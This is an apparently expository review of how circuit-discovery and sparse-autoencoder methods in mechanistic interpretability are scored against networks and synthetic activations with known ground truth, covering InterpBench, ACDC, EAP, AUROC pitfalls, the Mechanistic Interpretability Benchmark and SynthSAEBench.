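Interchange interventions are a somewhat favourable test because the networks were also trained with them, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the check with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the node effects for four of their networks, with a range where components differ.

| Task | Components | Interchange | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x so far | In circuit | 1.00 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.72–0.97 |
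| | Outside | 0–0.09 | 0–0.09 | 0–0.43 |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | In circuit | 0.71–0.99 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.82–0.98 |
| | Outside | 0 | 0 | 0–1.00 |
| Spam detection | In circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |
| | Outside | 0 | 0 | 0–0.10 |
| Sentiment of emojis | In circuit | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| | Outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation supports the answer key in all four cases, but zero ablation supports it only for the emoji network. In the spam network, zeroing the circuit component had no effect, while zeroing a component outside the circuit changed 10% of answers. Outside components could matter only when zeroed because they contribute a constant. There is a reasonable case for leaving such a constant out of the circuit, since it carries no information about the input. However, scoring a method that relies on zero ablation against this answer key would be unfair without first checking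 that zero ablation agrees with the key.

These tests changed one component at a time, and the results were worse when the team mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100% and was below 90% for half of them. Almost none of the x-counting network's answers were within 0.05 of the correct share. About 84% were within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Someone who ran the usual faithfulness test on these circuits might have rejected several, even though the networks were trained to use them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing many activations with their means at once produces activations unlike those the network normally encounters.

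*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the known circuits of ten of the later networks. With everything else in the networks resampled, the circuits gave the same answers as the full networks on 97.33% to 100% of new cases. The improvement may be because resampling disturbed the networks less than averages did, or because the later training method, with its many simultaneous swaps, produced cleaner circuits. The study did not compare these explanations.

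The level of detail in the ground truth also matters. InterpBench's own test keeps or removes whole components, whereas many discovery methods choose individual edges. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the edges listed in the benchmark could omit contributions that this test preserves. They instead kept every outgoing edge of each circuit component and checked that the converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original.

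Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found less variety in the released collection than its size suggests. They counted 84 compiled cases and two IOI cases. One compiled case had a defective network, and 48 others duplicated the circuits of eight cases that the team kept. Two-thirds of the compiled cases (56 of 84) therefore share eight circuits, and an average over the whole collection mostly reflects performance on those eight. Many of the tasks apply one function to each number, such as squaring or cubing it, so some duplication is unsurprising.

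The team also tried to build networks from 30 TracrBench programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight. Strict training evidently does not guarantee a usable test network. Anyone who builds one should reload the saved weights and test the network's behaviour before checking its circuit.

### How realistic the networks are

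Gupta and colleagues offered two main kinds of evidence that their networks resemble ordinary ones, one of which was the distribution of weights. For the x-counting task, they compared histograms of weights using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ (0 means they are identical). The divergence from an ordinary network was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. But a histogram doesn't show where each weight is, so shuffling all the weights in an ordinary network would ruin the network without changing the histogram.

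In the other, more informative test, the team ran ACDC, a method that removes edges with little effect, on compiled, strictly trained and ordinary networks. They then mean-ablated the components that ACDC rejected and measured accuracy at different ACDC settings. Across five tasks, the results for strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. The circuits of compiled networks were also usually easier to identify with ACDC. These results are good evidence that strict training is an improvement, although they come from a single discovery method.

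Some differences could affect other methods. The strictly trained networks had very small gradients, which may be a side effect of training them to 100% on both measures. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network, and some discovery methods use them to estimate which edges matter. These methods could do badly on these networks for a reason that does not apply to language models. Tan and colleagues point out that the networks also lack layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales each component's input from the residual stream. With normalisation, the effect of one component's output depends on everything else in the stream.

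The networks are also very small, and each performs one task. Components of a language model may contribute to many tasks, and the circuits for those tasks can overlap. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

Circuit components can be much harder to identify in a language model than in a network built with a known circuit. In InterpBench's IOI network, interchange interventions on the median circuit component changed 99% of answers, and no component outside the circuit changed more than 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2, using the circuit that experts had published. The median was 1.4% for components in that circuit and 0.8% for those outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These figures exclude GPT-2's first MLP because the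 experts had not studied it, but interventions on it changed 99.9% of answers.

The published circuit may be incomplete, so these figures don't establish which components GPT-2 uses. They suggest that GPT-2 spreads the task across many components or has backup components. A method that looks for components with large individual effects would do well on InterpBench's IOI network but could struggle on GPT-2.

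### Predicting performance on language models

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits on InterpBench won't give faithful results on leading language models. They call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, which is confusing because they are treating it as an easy test that any good method should pass. Lindner and colleagues more clearly describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar rather than full validation.

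A method that fails on a compiled network because the circuit is hard to find may well fail on a language model too, since a language model is much larger and its components do more. Failures caused by the way the benchmark was built may not carry over. For example, a method might fail because the network's gradients are unusually small, because the method uses zero ablation, or because it needs many features. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should find out why it failed, for instance by checking whether its estimates of each edge's effect match direct interventions. Compiled networks are useful for this debugging because their ground truth is less open to dispute.

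Success on these small networks is harder to extrapolate. Recovering their circuits rules out some basic faults in a method, but we can't use it to predict the method's score on a language model. Tan and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to networks with constructed circuits.

Researchers have nevertheless found new uses for InterpBench. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested a new discovery method on 16 of its cases. Tan and colleagues trained a network on its known circuits to predict circuits in unseen cases. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components across 84 circuits, based on the original RASP programs, for checking explanations written by AI agents. The variety of tasks makes an agent less likely to simply repeat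 a famous result, but the benchmark has been public since 2024, so an agent could have seen some of the answers in training.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built many networks to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and used strict training to produce 100 networks for each algorithm. The networks had two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. This variety helps show whether a method detects the algorithm or only the network's size and shape.

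Sun and Toneva used these networks to test a method that compares activations to estimate whether two networks use the same algorithm. Scores were high for networks that shared an algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on the IOI task. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits. The scores were consistent with this finding, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

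This is encouraging evidence that a method tested on constructed networks can work on language models, but it is limited because it relies on published circuits for the language models. Two of the Pythia models were also more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and the reason is unclear.

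## Scoring a recovered circuit against the known one

When a network has a known circuit, researchers can score a discovery method by comparing the edges it returns with the true ones. A method can score high and still return many wrong edges, and a low score can come from a mismatch between the method and the known circuit.

### How discovery methods choose edges

Most discovery methods compare the network's run on a clean input, which elicits the behaviour of interest, with its run on a corrupted input, which has the same form but a different answer. To remove an edge, a method usually resamples it. The receiving component gets the sender's output from the corrupted run, while the sender's other recipients still get its clean output. The method then measures the change in a chosen quantity L, such as the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong answers.

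ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, does this directly:

1. It starts with the full graph and the component closest to the output.
2. It removes one of that component's incoming edges and measures how far the output moves.
3. If the change is below a threshold, it leaves the edge out. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
4. It repeats the test for all the other edges, working back towards the input. The remaining edges form the circuit.

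*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires running the network for every candidate edge. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC often takes hours to identify one circuit.

ACDC tests each edge without restoring those it has already discarded, so it can miss one edge of a redundant pair. Suppose two edges each carry a 1 on the clean input and a 0 on the corrupted one, and the network outputs the larger of the two values. Removing one edge leaves the output at 1, so ACDC discards it. Removing the other then changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. A method that tested each edge separately in the full network would measure no effect from either and could discard both.

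Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing an edge from gradients. In the notation of Seth and colleagues, the score for the edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs, and ∂L/∂x_v is the rate at which L responds to small changes in the input to v. If the two outputs differ by 2 and L changes by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives the rates for every component, so EAP can score all the edges together.

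The estimate assumes the rate stays constant throughout the change. Suppose L = 2z − z², where z is what the edge carries, and z is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Removing the edge lowers L from 1 to 0, so the edge matters. But the rate is 2 − 2z, which is zero when z = 1, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the rate at several points between the corrupted and clean values. With four points (z = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the rates are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the score is 0.75. With ten points it is 0.9, which is closer to the true change of 1. Each additional point requires computing another gradient.

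Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. Each component has a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and training adjusts all the values together to minimise

(difference from the full network's output) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

A higher λ penalises large circuits more heavily, so the recovered circuit is smaller. The original method masks nodes, and a later version masks edges.

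### Precision, recall and the ROC curve

Suppose a network has 100 edges, of which 10 are in the true circuit. A method returns 12 edges, and 8 of them are correct. Four standard measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, 8/12 or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of true edges that the method returned, 8/10 or 0.80.
- The false-positive rate is the share of edges outside the true circuit that the method wrongly returned, 4/90 or 4.4%.
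- Accuracy is the share of all edges that the method classified correctly. It kept 8 true edges and left out 86 others, so its accuracy is 94%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most edges are outside the circuit. A method that returned no edges would score 90%. The false-positive rate can mislead for the same reason, as the last row of the table shows.

| Result | Edges | True edges | Returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
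|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 100 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 4.4% | 94% |
| Nothing returned | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Larger network | 1,000 | 10 | 52 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 4.4% | 95.4% |

The larger network has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first example. But 4.4% of 990 edges is 44 wrong edges, so precision falls to about 15%, even though accuracy rises slightly.

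All these figures depend on how many edges the method returns. Researchers can control this number through ACDC's threshold, λ in subnetwork probing, or the number of top-scoring edges they keep from EAP. To compare methods without choosing one setting, they often vary the setting and plot recall against the false-positive rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the AUROC.

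If a method ranks all the edges, its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a method ranks five edges in the order true, false, true, false, false. The true edge ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false edge, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

A ranking can have a high AUROC even when its top-ranked edges are all false. Suppose that, in the larger network, 44 false edges rank above all 10 true edges and the other 946 false edges rank below them. The AUROC is 946/990, or 0.96, yet a circuit made from the top 10 edges, or even the top 44, would contain no true edges. Average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each true edge's rank, is only 0.11 in this case. Researchers who report AUROC should therefore also report average precision, or the precision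 and recall of a circuit about as large as the true one.

### When the answer key depends on the ablation

Even in a compiled network, the set of true edges depends on what counts as removing an edge. Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled x-counting network. Its attention head receives the MLP's markers and also has an edge directly from the input, from which it uses only the positions of the letters.

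The head uses only the position information from this edge, which is the same in every string. Resampling the edge from another string therefore has no effect on the head, so the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit under that test. But it does count under zero ablation, because setting the edge's value to zero destroys the position information and changes the output.

The ACDC paper tested ACDC and two other methods on this network and on one that reverses a sequence. Its ground-truth circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods used or approximated resampling, and none recovered the circuits completely. Miller and colleagues later scored edge-level versions of the three methods against the edges needed under resampling, and all three recovered both circuits perfectly.

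The comparison shows that part of the earlier error came from the answer key, although perfect recovery of two tiny compiled circuits is not a demanding test. Whether the position edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Researchers can decide either way, as long as the answer key and the discovery method follow the same decision. Because InterpBench trained its networks with interchange interventions, resampling is the natural choice there.

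### Converting between nodes and edges

Some methods select nodes and others select edges, so comparing them requires converting one kind of result into the other. A common rule includes an edge if the method selected both of its nodes, but this can add many wrong edges. Suppose the true circuit is a chain of ten components, each passing information only to the next, so it has nine edges. If every component could also feed every later one, there would be 45 possible edges. A method that identified all ten nodes perfectly would be scored as having found nine correct edges and 36 wrong ones, a precision of 0.2.

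Changing the threshold may not help. Miller and colleagues point out that two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not, so a method that scores only nodes may be unable to rank the edges correctly. They rewrote the node-based methods to score edges, which avoided converting node scores to edge scores.

Attention heads raise a similar problem. Each head has three inputs: query, key and value. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what information it moves. Discovery methods often treat these inputs separately, but the training behind InterpBench specified only which heads belong to the circuit, so a head can perform its role through any of its inputs. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a whole head as selected if a method selected any part of it.

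This is fair to the methods, but the benchmark cannot detect when a method identifies the right head and the wrong input. It generally makes sense to score at the level of detail the ground truth specifies, and to apply the same conversion to the recovered and true circuits.

### Rankings on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on InterpBench's 16 main networks and calculated each method's edge AUROC on each network. The table compares ACDC with the other four. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no advantage.

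| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, and the team concludes that the two are equally good on these tasks. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference. On one network, which checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

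Edge-level subnetwork probing has a tiny effect size (0.541) but a p-value below 0.05. The choice of test probably explains this odd result. The team reports using an unpaired test, but several of the p-values match those of a paired test, which compares two methods network by network. The smallest p-value in the study, 0.000031, is the lowest that a two-sided signed-rank test can give for 16 networks (2/2¹⁶). A paired test suits this experiment and can detect a small but consistent lead. The effect size ignores the pairing, so it mostly reflects how much the two sets of scores overlap.

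ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing was much larger with masks on nodes (0.742) than with masks on edges (0.541). Much of the node-level method's disadvantage may therefore come from converting its masks to edges.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' very small gradients could explain the weaker results for EAP and subnetwork probing. But small gradients alone would not hurt EAP, because shrinking them all by the same factor would leave its ranking of the edges unchanged. A more plausible explanation is that training a network until its answers are almost perfect can leave L nearly flat around the clean input, as in the example where EAP gave an important edge a score of 0. EAP-IG also uses gradients away from the clean input, which would explain why it did well.

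### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Language models have no comparable answer key, so researchers have often scored methods by their agreement with circuits that experts published, which are not known to be the true circuits. Hsu and colleagues tested a method this way that splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen source and the rest. Across three tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), it found the attention heads in the published circuits with an average AUROC of 0.97 and outperformed ACDC and EAP.

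The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly scores circuits by behaviour rather than against a known circuit. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It also includes one small network trained to follow a known IOI circuit, the only network for which it reports AUROC. A private test set makes it harder for researchers to tune their methods to the test.

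For the language models, the benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it matches the full network. The benchmark measures f for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and summarises the results in two scores:

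- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

If f were 0.5 at every size, CPR and CMD would both be 0.5. If f were 1.5 at every size, CMD would still be 0.5, but CPR would rise to 1.5. A circuit therefore gets a higher CPR if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does. CPR is useful for finding components that support a behaviour, but CMD is better for explaining what the network does. Both scores give little weight to small circuits, because circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the size range.

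Mueller and colleagues found that methods based on attribution (such as EAP) or learned masks were best at locating circuits. In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). One team averaged the edge scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask. On IOI in GPT-2, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the better form of EAP-IG, but CMD stayed at 0.03. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right answer about 2.4 times as strongly as the full network, averaged over all circuit sizes. The benchmark defines a higher CPR as better, but this increase is not evidence that the circuit is more accurate.

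Another team resampled the training data and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. It also changed how it selected edges from the remaining scores. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.08 or lower on eight of the nine combinations of model and task the team entered. On the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary EAP.

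On the small network with a known circuit, EAP with mean ablation had an AUROC of 0.78, ahead of EAP with resampling (0.73) and the form of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs (0.71). But mean ablation did worst on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.29 compared with 0.03 for each of the other two. One likely reason is that the benchmark evaluates every circuit with resampling, which favours methods that used resampling to find it. The AUROC differences may also be partly noise, since they come from a single network on which a random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. Arad and colleagues list no AUROC for any of the new entries, so we don't know whether the gains in CPR and CMD reflect better recovery.

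To compare nodes with edges, the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a node-level circuit reaches the size limit sooner. Under this rule, node attribution scored lower than EAP on IOI in GPT-2 (a CPR of 0.28 against 1.20) but higher on multiple-choice questions in Llama (1.69 against 1.00).

### Learning to locate circuits

The methods above start from scratch on each new network. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network, a network that takes a graph as input, to recognise circuit edges in networks with known circuits. For each edge, the graph network receives activations from the clean and corrupted runs, along with gradients. It also passes information between connected edges, so its score for one edge can depend on others. This could help with redundant edges, whose importance is hard to judge one edge at a time.

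A learned localiser could do well just by memorising circuits, especially since many InterpBench cases share the same one. The team therefore grouped related cases and never split a group between training and testing. Two cases counted as related if any of these checks matched:

- The programs were the same apart from names and constants.
- The programs had the same structure.
- Analysis of the programs certified that they behaved identically.
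- The circuits were the same.
- The circuits had the same shape, with the same type of component in each place.

This left 25 training cases in seven groups and 16 test cases, each from a different group. The test was also demanding because its largest network had 1,520 edges, compared with 262 for the largest training network.

The team compared 46 versions of the localiser and chose one by cross-validation on held-out training groups. Its median edge AUROC on the test cases was 0.946 (interquartile range 0.841 to 0.980). Without information passing between edges, the median was 0.926. The difference is only weak evidence that passing information helps, because both medians had standard deviations of about 0.014 across training runs with different random seeds.

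Seven groups were also too few for reliable cross-validation. Another version scored 0.931 in cross-validation, close to the chosen version's 0.942, but its median on the test cases was only 0.816. Some rejected versions did better on the test than the chosen one, but the team was right not to switch, because choosing a version by its test score would have made that score overestimate performance.

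The way the team calculated AUROC changed the ranking. Its main evaluation followed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in using circuits of ten fixed sizes and joining the points with straight lines. In a network with 110 edges, the three smallest sizes (0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%) allow no edges, so the curve can miss a good deal of detail. On this measure, EAP-IG had the highest median, and the localiser's median was slightly higher than those of ACDC and EAP. When the team recalculated the curves using every available threshold and reselected the localiser by the same standard, ACDC and EAP moved ahead of the localiser, and ACDC overtook EAP-IG for first place.

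The table gives the medians from this second calculation. It also shows precision and recall from the main evaluation, for circuits limited to the size of the true one.

| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Learned localiser | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
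| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

The median true circuit contained only 5.7% of the edges, so a method could have a high AUROC and still make many mistakes. The localiser's AUROC was about 0.95, but it typically recovered fewer than half of the true edges when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit. ACDC had the best precision but still missed more than 40% of the true edges.

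The second calculation is not completely fair either, because the curves for ACDC and subnetwork probing come from 16 settings, while the other methods have a point for every distinct edge score. The coarser curves may understate the results for subnetwork probing.

EAP beat both forms of subnetwork probing here, but in the original InterpBench comparison Gupta and colleagues found it significantly worse than every other method, including those two. The two studies used different sets of networks, and Tan and colleagues used validation cases to choose how to turn each method's scores into a circuit, including whether to ignore their signs. Either difference could have helped EAP. A researcher choosing a method for a new network should therefore rerun the candidates on known circuits that resemble the intended use, with the same ablation and circuit size, instead of relying on a published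 ranking.

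## Scoring recovered features against known ones

Features are harder to score than circuits. An analyst can list a circuit's components in advance, but nobody has a list of the features in an ordinary network, and features often don't line up with individual neurons. Researchers therefore test feature-finding methods on artificial activations built from features they chose. In these tests, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

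### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the activation is (1, 0). Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero (ReLU) gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both present with a value of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives 0.5 for each of them instead of 1. This interference does little harm when few features are present at once.

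In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

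z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ sets weak values to zero, and each column of W_dec is a direction that should match one of the network's features. Standard training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises latent activity. Newer designs control activity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns activation thresholds. Matryoshka SAEs also train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own.

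An SAE can score better on this objective by learning the wrong features. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and "golden retriever" is present only when "dog" is. An SAE with the two true directions needs both latents to represent a golden retriever, for a total activity of 2. An SAE whose second latent points along the sum of the two directions needs only that latent. It reconstructs the activation equally well with an activity of 1 (or 1.41, if directions must have length 1), so it scores better. But its "dog" latent is inactive on golden retrievers, and its second direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one.

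This fault, called absorption, also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which has a latent of its own.

### Known dictionaries and how to score against them

To create artificial activations, a researcher chooses a set of feature directions f_i and generates each sample as

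x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

where b_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. The SAE trains only on x. The researcher keeps the directions and the record of which features were present, and can compare the SAE with both. Four scores are common:

- Explained variance is 1 minus the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. It doesn't use the known features at all.
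- Best-match cosine similarity is the highest cosine similarity between a true direction and any decoder direction (0 means they are perpendicular).
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with at most one feature, using the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the similarity of the pairs. Despite the name, it is an average of cosine similarities, ignoring their signs.
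- Firing F1 treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and combines the detector's precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R).

A latent's direction and its firing can give different scores. In the dog example, the "dog" latent has exactly the right direction, but if a fifth of dogs are golden retrievers, it is active for only 80% of dogs. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.8/1.8, or 0.89.

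Averages can also hide a missed feature. Suppose one SAE matches three known directions at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and another matches all three at 0.68. Both have a mean of 0.68, but the first found two features and missed one, while the second found only rough approximations. Counting matches above 0.8 distinguishes them, giving two for the first SAE and none for the second. It is best to report this count, or the full distribution, alongside the mean.

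Some similarity arises by chance. In 100 dimensions, the best match to a given feature among 3,200 random directions would have an average similarity of roughly 0.35. A recovered dictionary of that size with a mean of 0.35 would therefore be no better than guessing, much as a trivial grouping of flip-flops can have a reasonably high NMI.

The score also depends on the matching rule. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each. Best-match scoring gives credit for both features, whereas one-to-one matching gives credit for only one. However, MCC averages over only as many pairs as the smaller set allows, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could score a perfect 1 on data with 16,384 features while having no latent for 12,288 of them.

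### High explained variance, few features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present in each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity matched those of the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its best match scored above 0.8.

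When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

In a second test, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

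This test is easy in some ways, because the features really are linear directions and they occur independently, which makes them easier to separate. But the interference is severe. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 0.1, so 20 features together add noise of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to the reading of any other feature. A feature that is present contributes about 1 to its own reading, and in a typical sample around 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1 from noise alone. An encoder that used the true directions would therefore often choose the wrong features, which weakens the reward for finding those directions.

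TopK scored 99.9% on the equal-frequency problem, so the problem was solvable and the data can't explain the other three designs' weaker results. It is less clear whether the data limited results in the uneven case, because nobody has shown how many of the rarest features any method could recover from the same samples. The 43% might be close to the limit or far below it. Explained variance is a poor measure of recovery in either case, since SAEs that found almost no features still scored 0.67 on it.

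### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The features vary in frequency, and some tend to occur together. They form hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can appear only with its parent "dog", and features with the same parent exclude each other. By the same rough calculation as before, interference adds noise of only about 21% of a typical feature's strength, so absent features should rarely read as high as present ones.

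The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Of the five designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. The activations therefore contained enough information for a higher score, although the comparison is a little unfair because the SAEs had no labels.

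Matching pursuit SAEs had the opposite profile. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. As a result, they had the best explained variance but poor recovery, so someone choosing a design by explained variance alone would have picked the wrong one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions, explained variance went up for these SAEs while MCC and F1 went down. The SAEs were evidently using accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

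Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails when features are linear by construction has little chance of working on a language model. They therefore argue that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training. Part of the problem may be the limited number of latents, which rewards an SAE for merging features that occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but see it as part of the problem to solve, because SAEs for language models also have too few latents.

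Rankings on the benchmark also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on it with their own training settings. With 20 active latents, TopK had the highest average best match (0.64) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.31). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs, not including TopK, and ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, while Korznikov and colleagues ranked it below both. The two teams also used slightly different recovery scores, so neither ranking shows which design is best.

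### Partly random SAEs

For real language models, researchers have no known dictionary and rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder must keep each direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point.
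- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting features, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

If a score measures how well an SAE has learned features, full training should improve it a lot. In the headline results on Gemma 2 2B, full training changed three such scores only slightly. For interpretability, meaning how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when that latent is active, the best partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 with full training. Sparse probing, which tests whether single latents reveal concepts such as sentiment, gave 0.69 against 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. It gave 0.73 against 0.72.

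These figures come from different baselines, however, and no single baseline matched full training on everything. The table shows the results for BatchTopK.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

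Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match full training overall. The editing results are informative at only one of the three layers, because every SAE scored about 0.5 at the other two.

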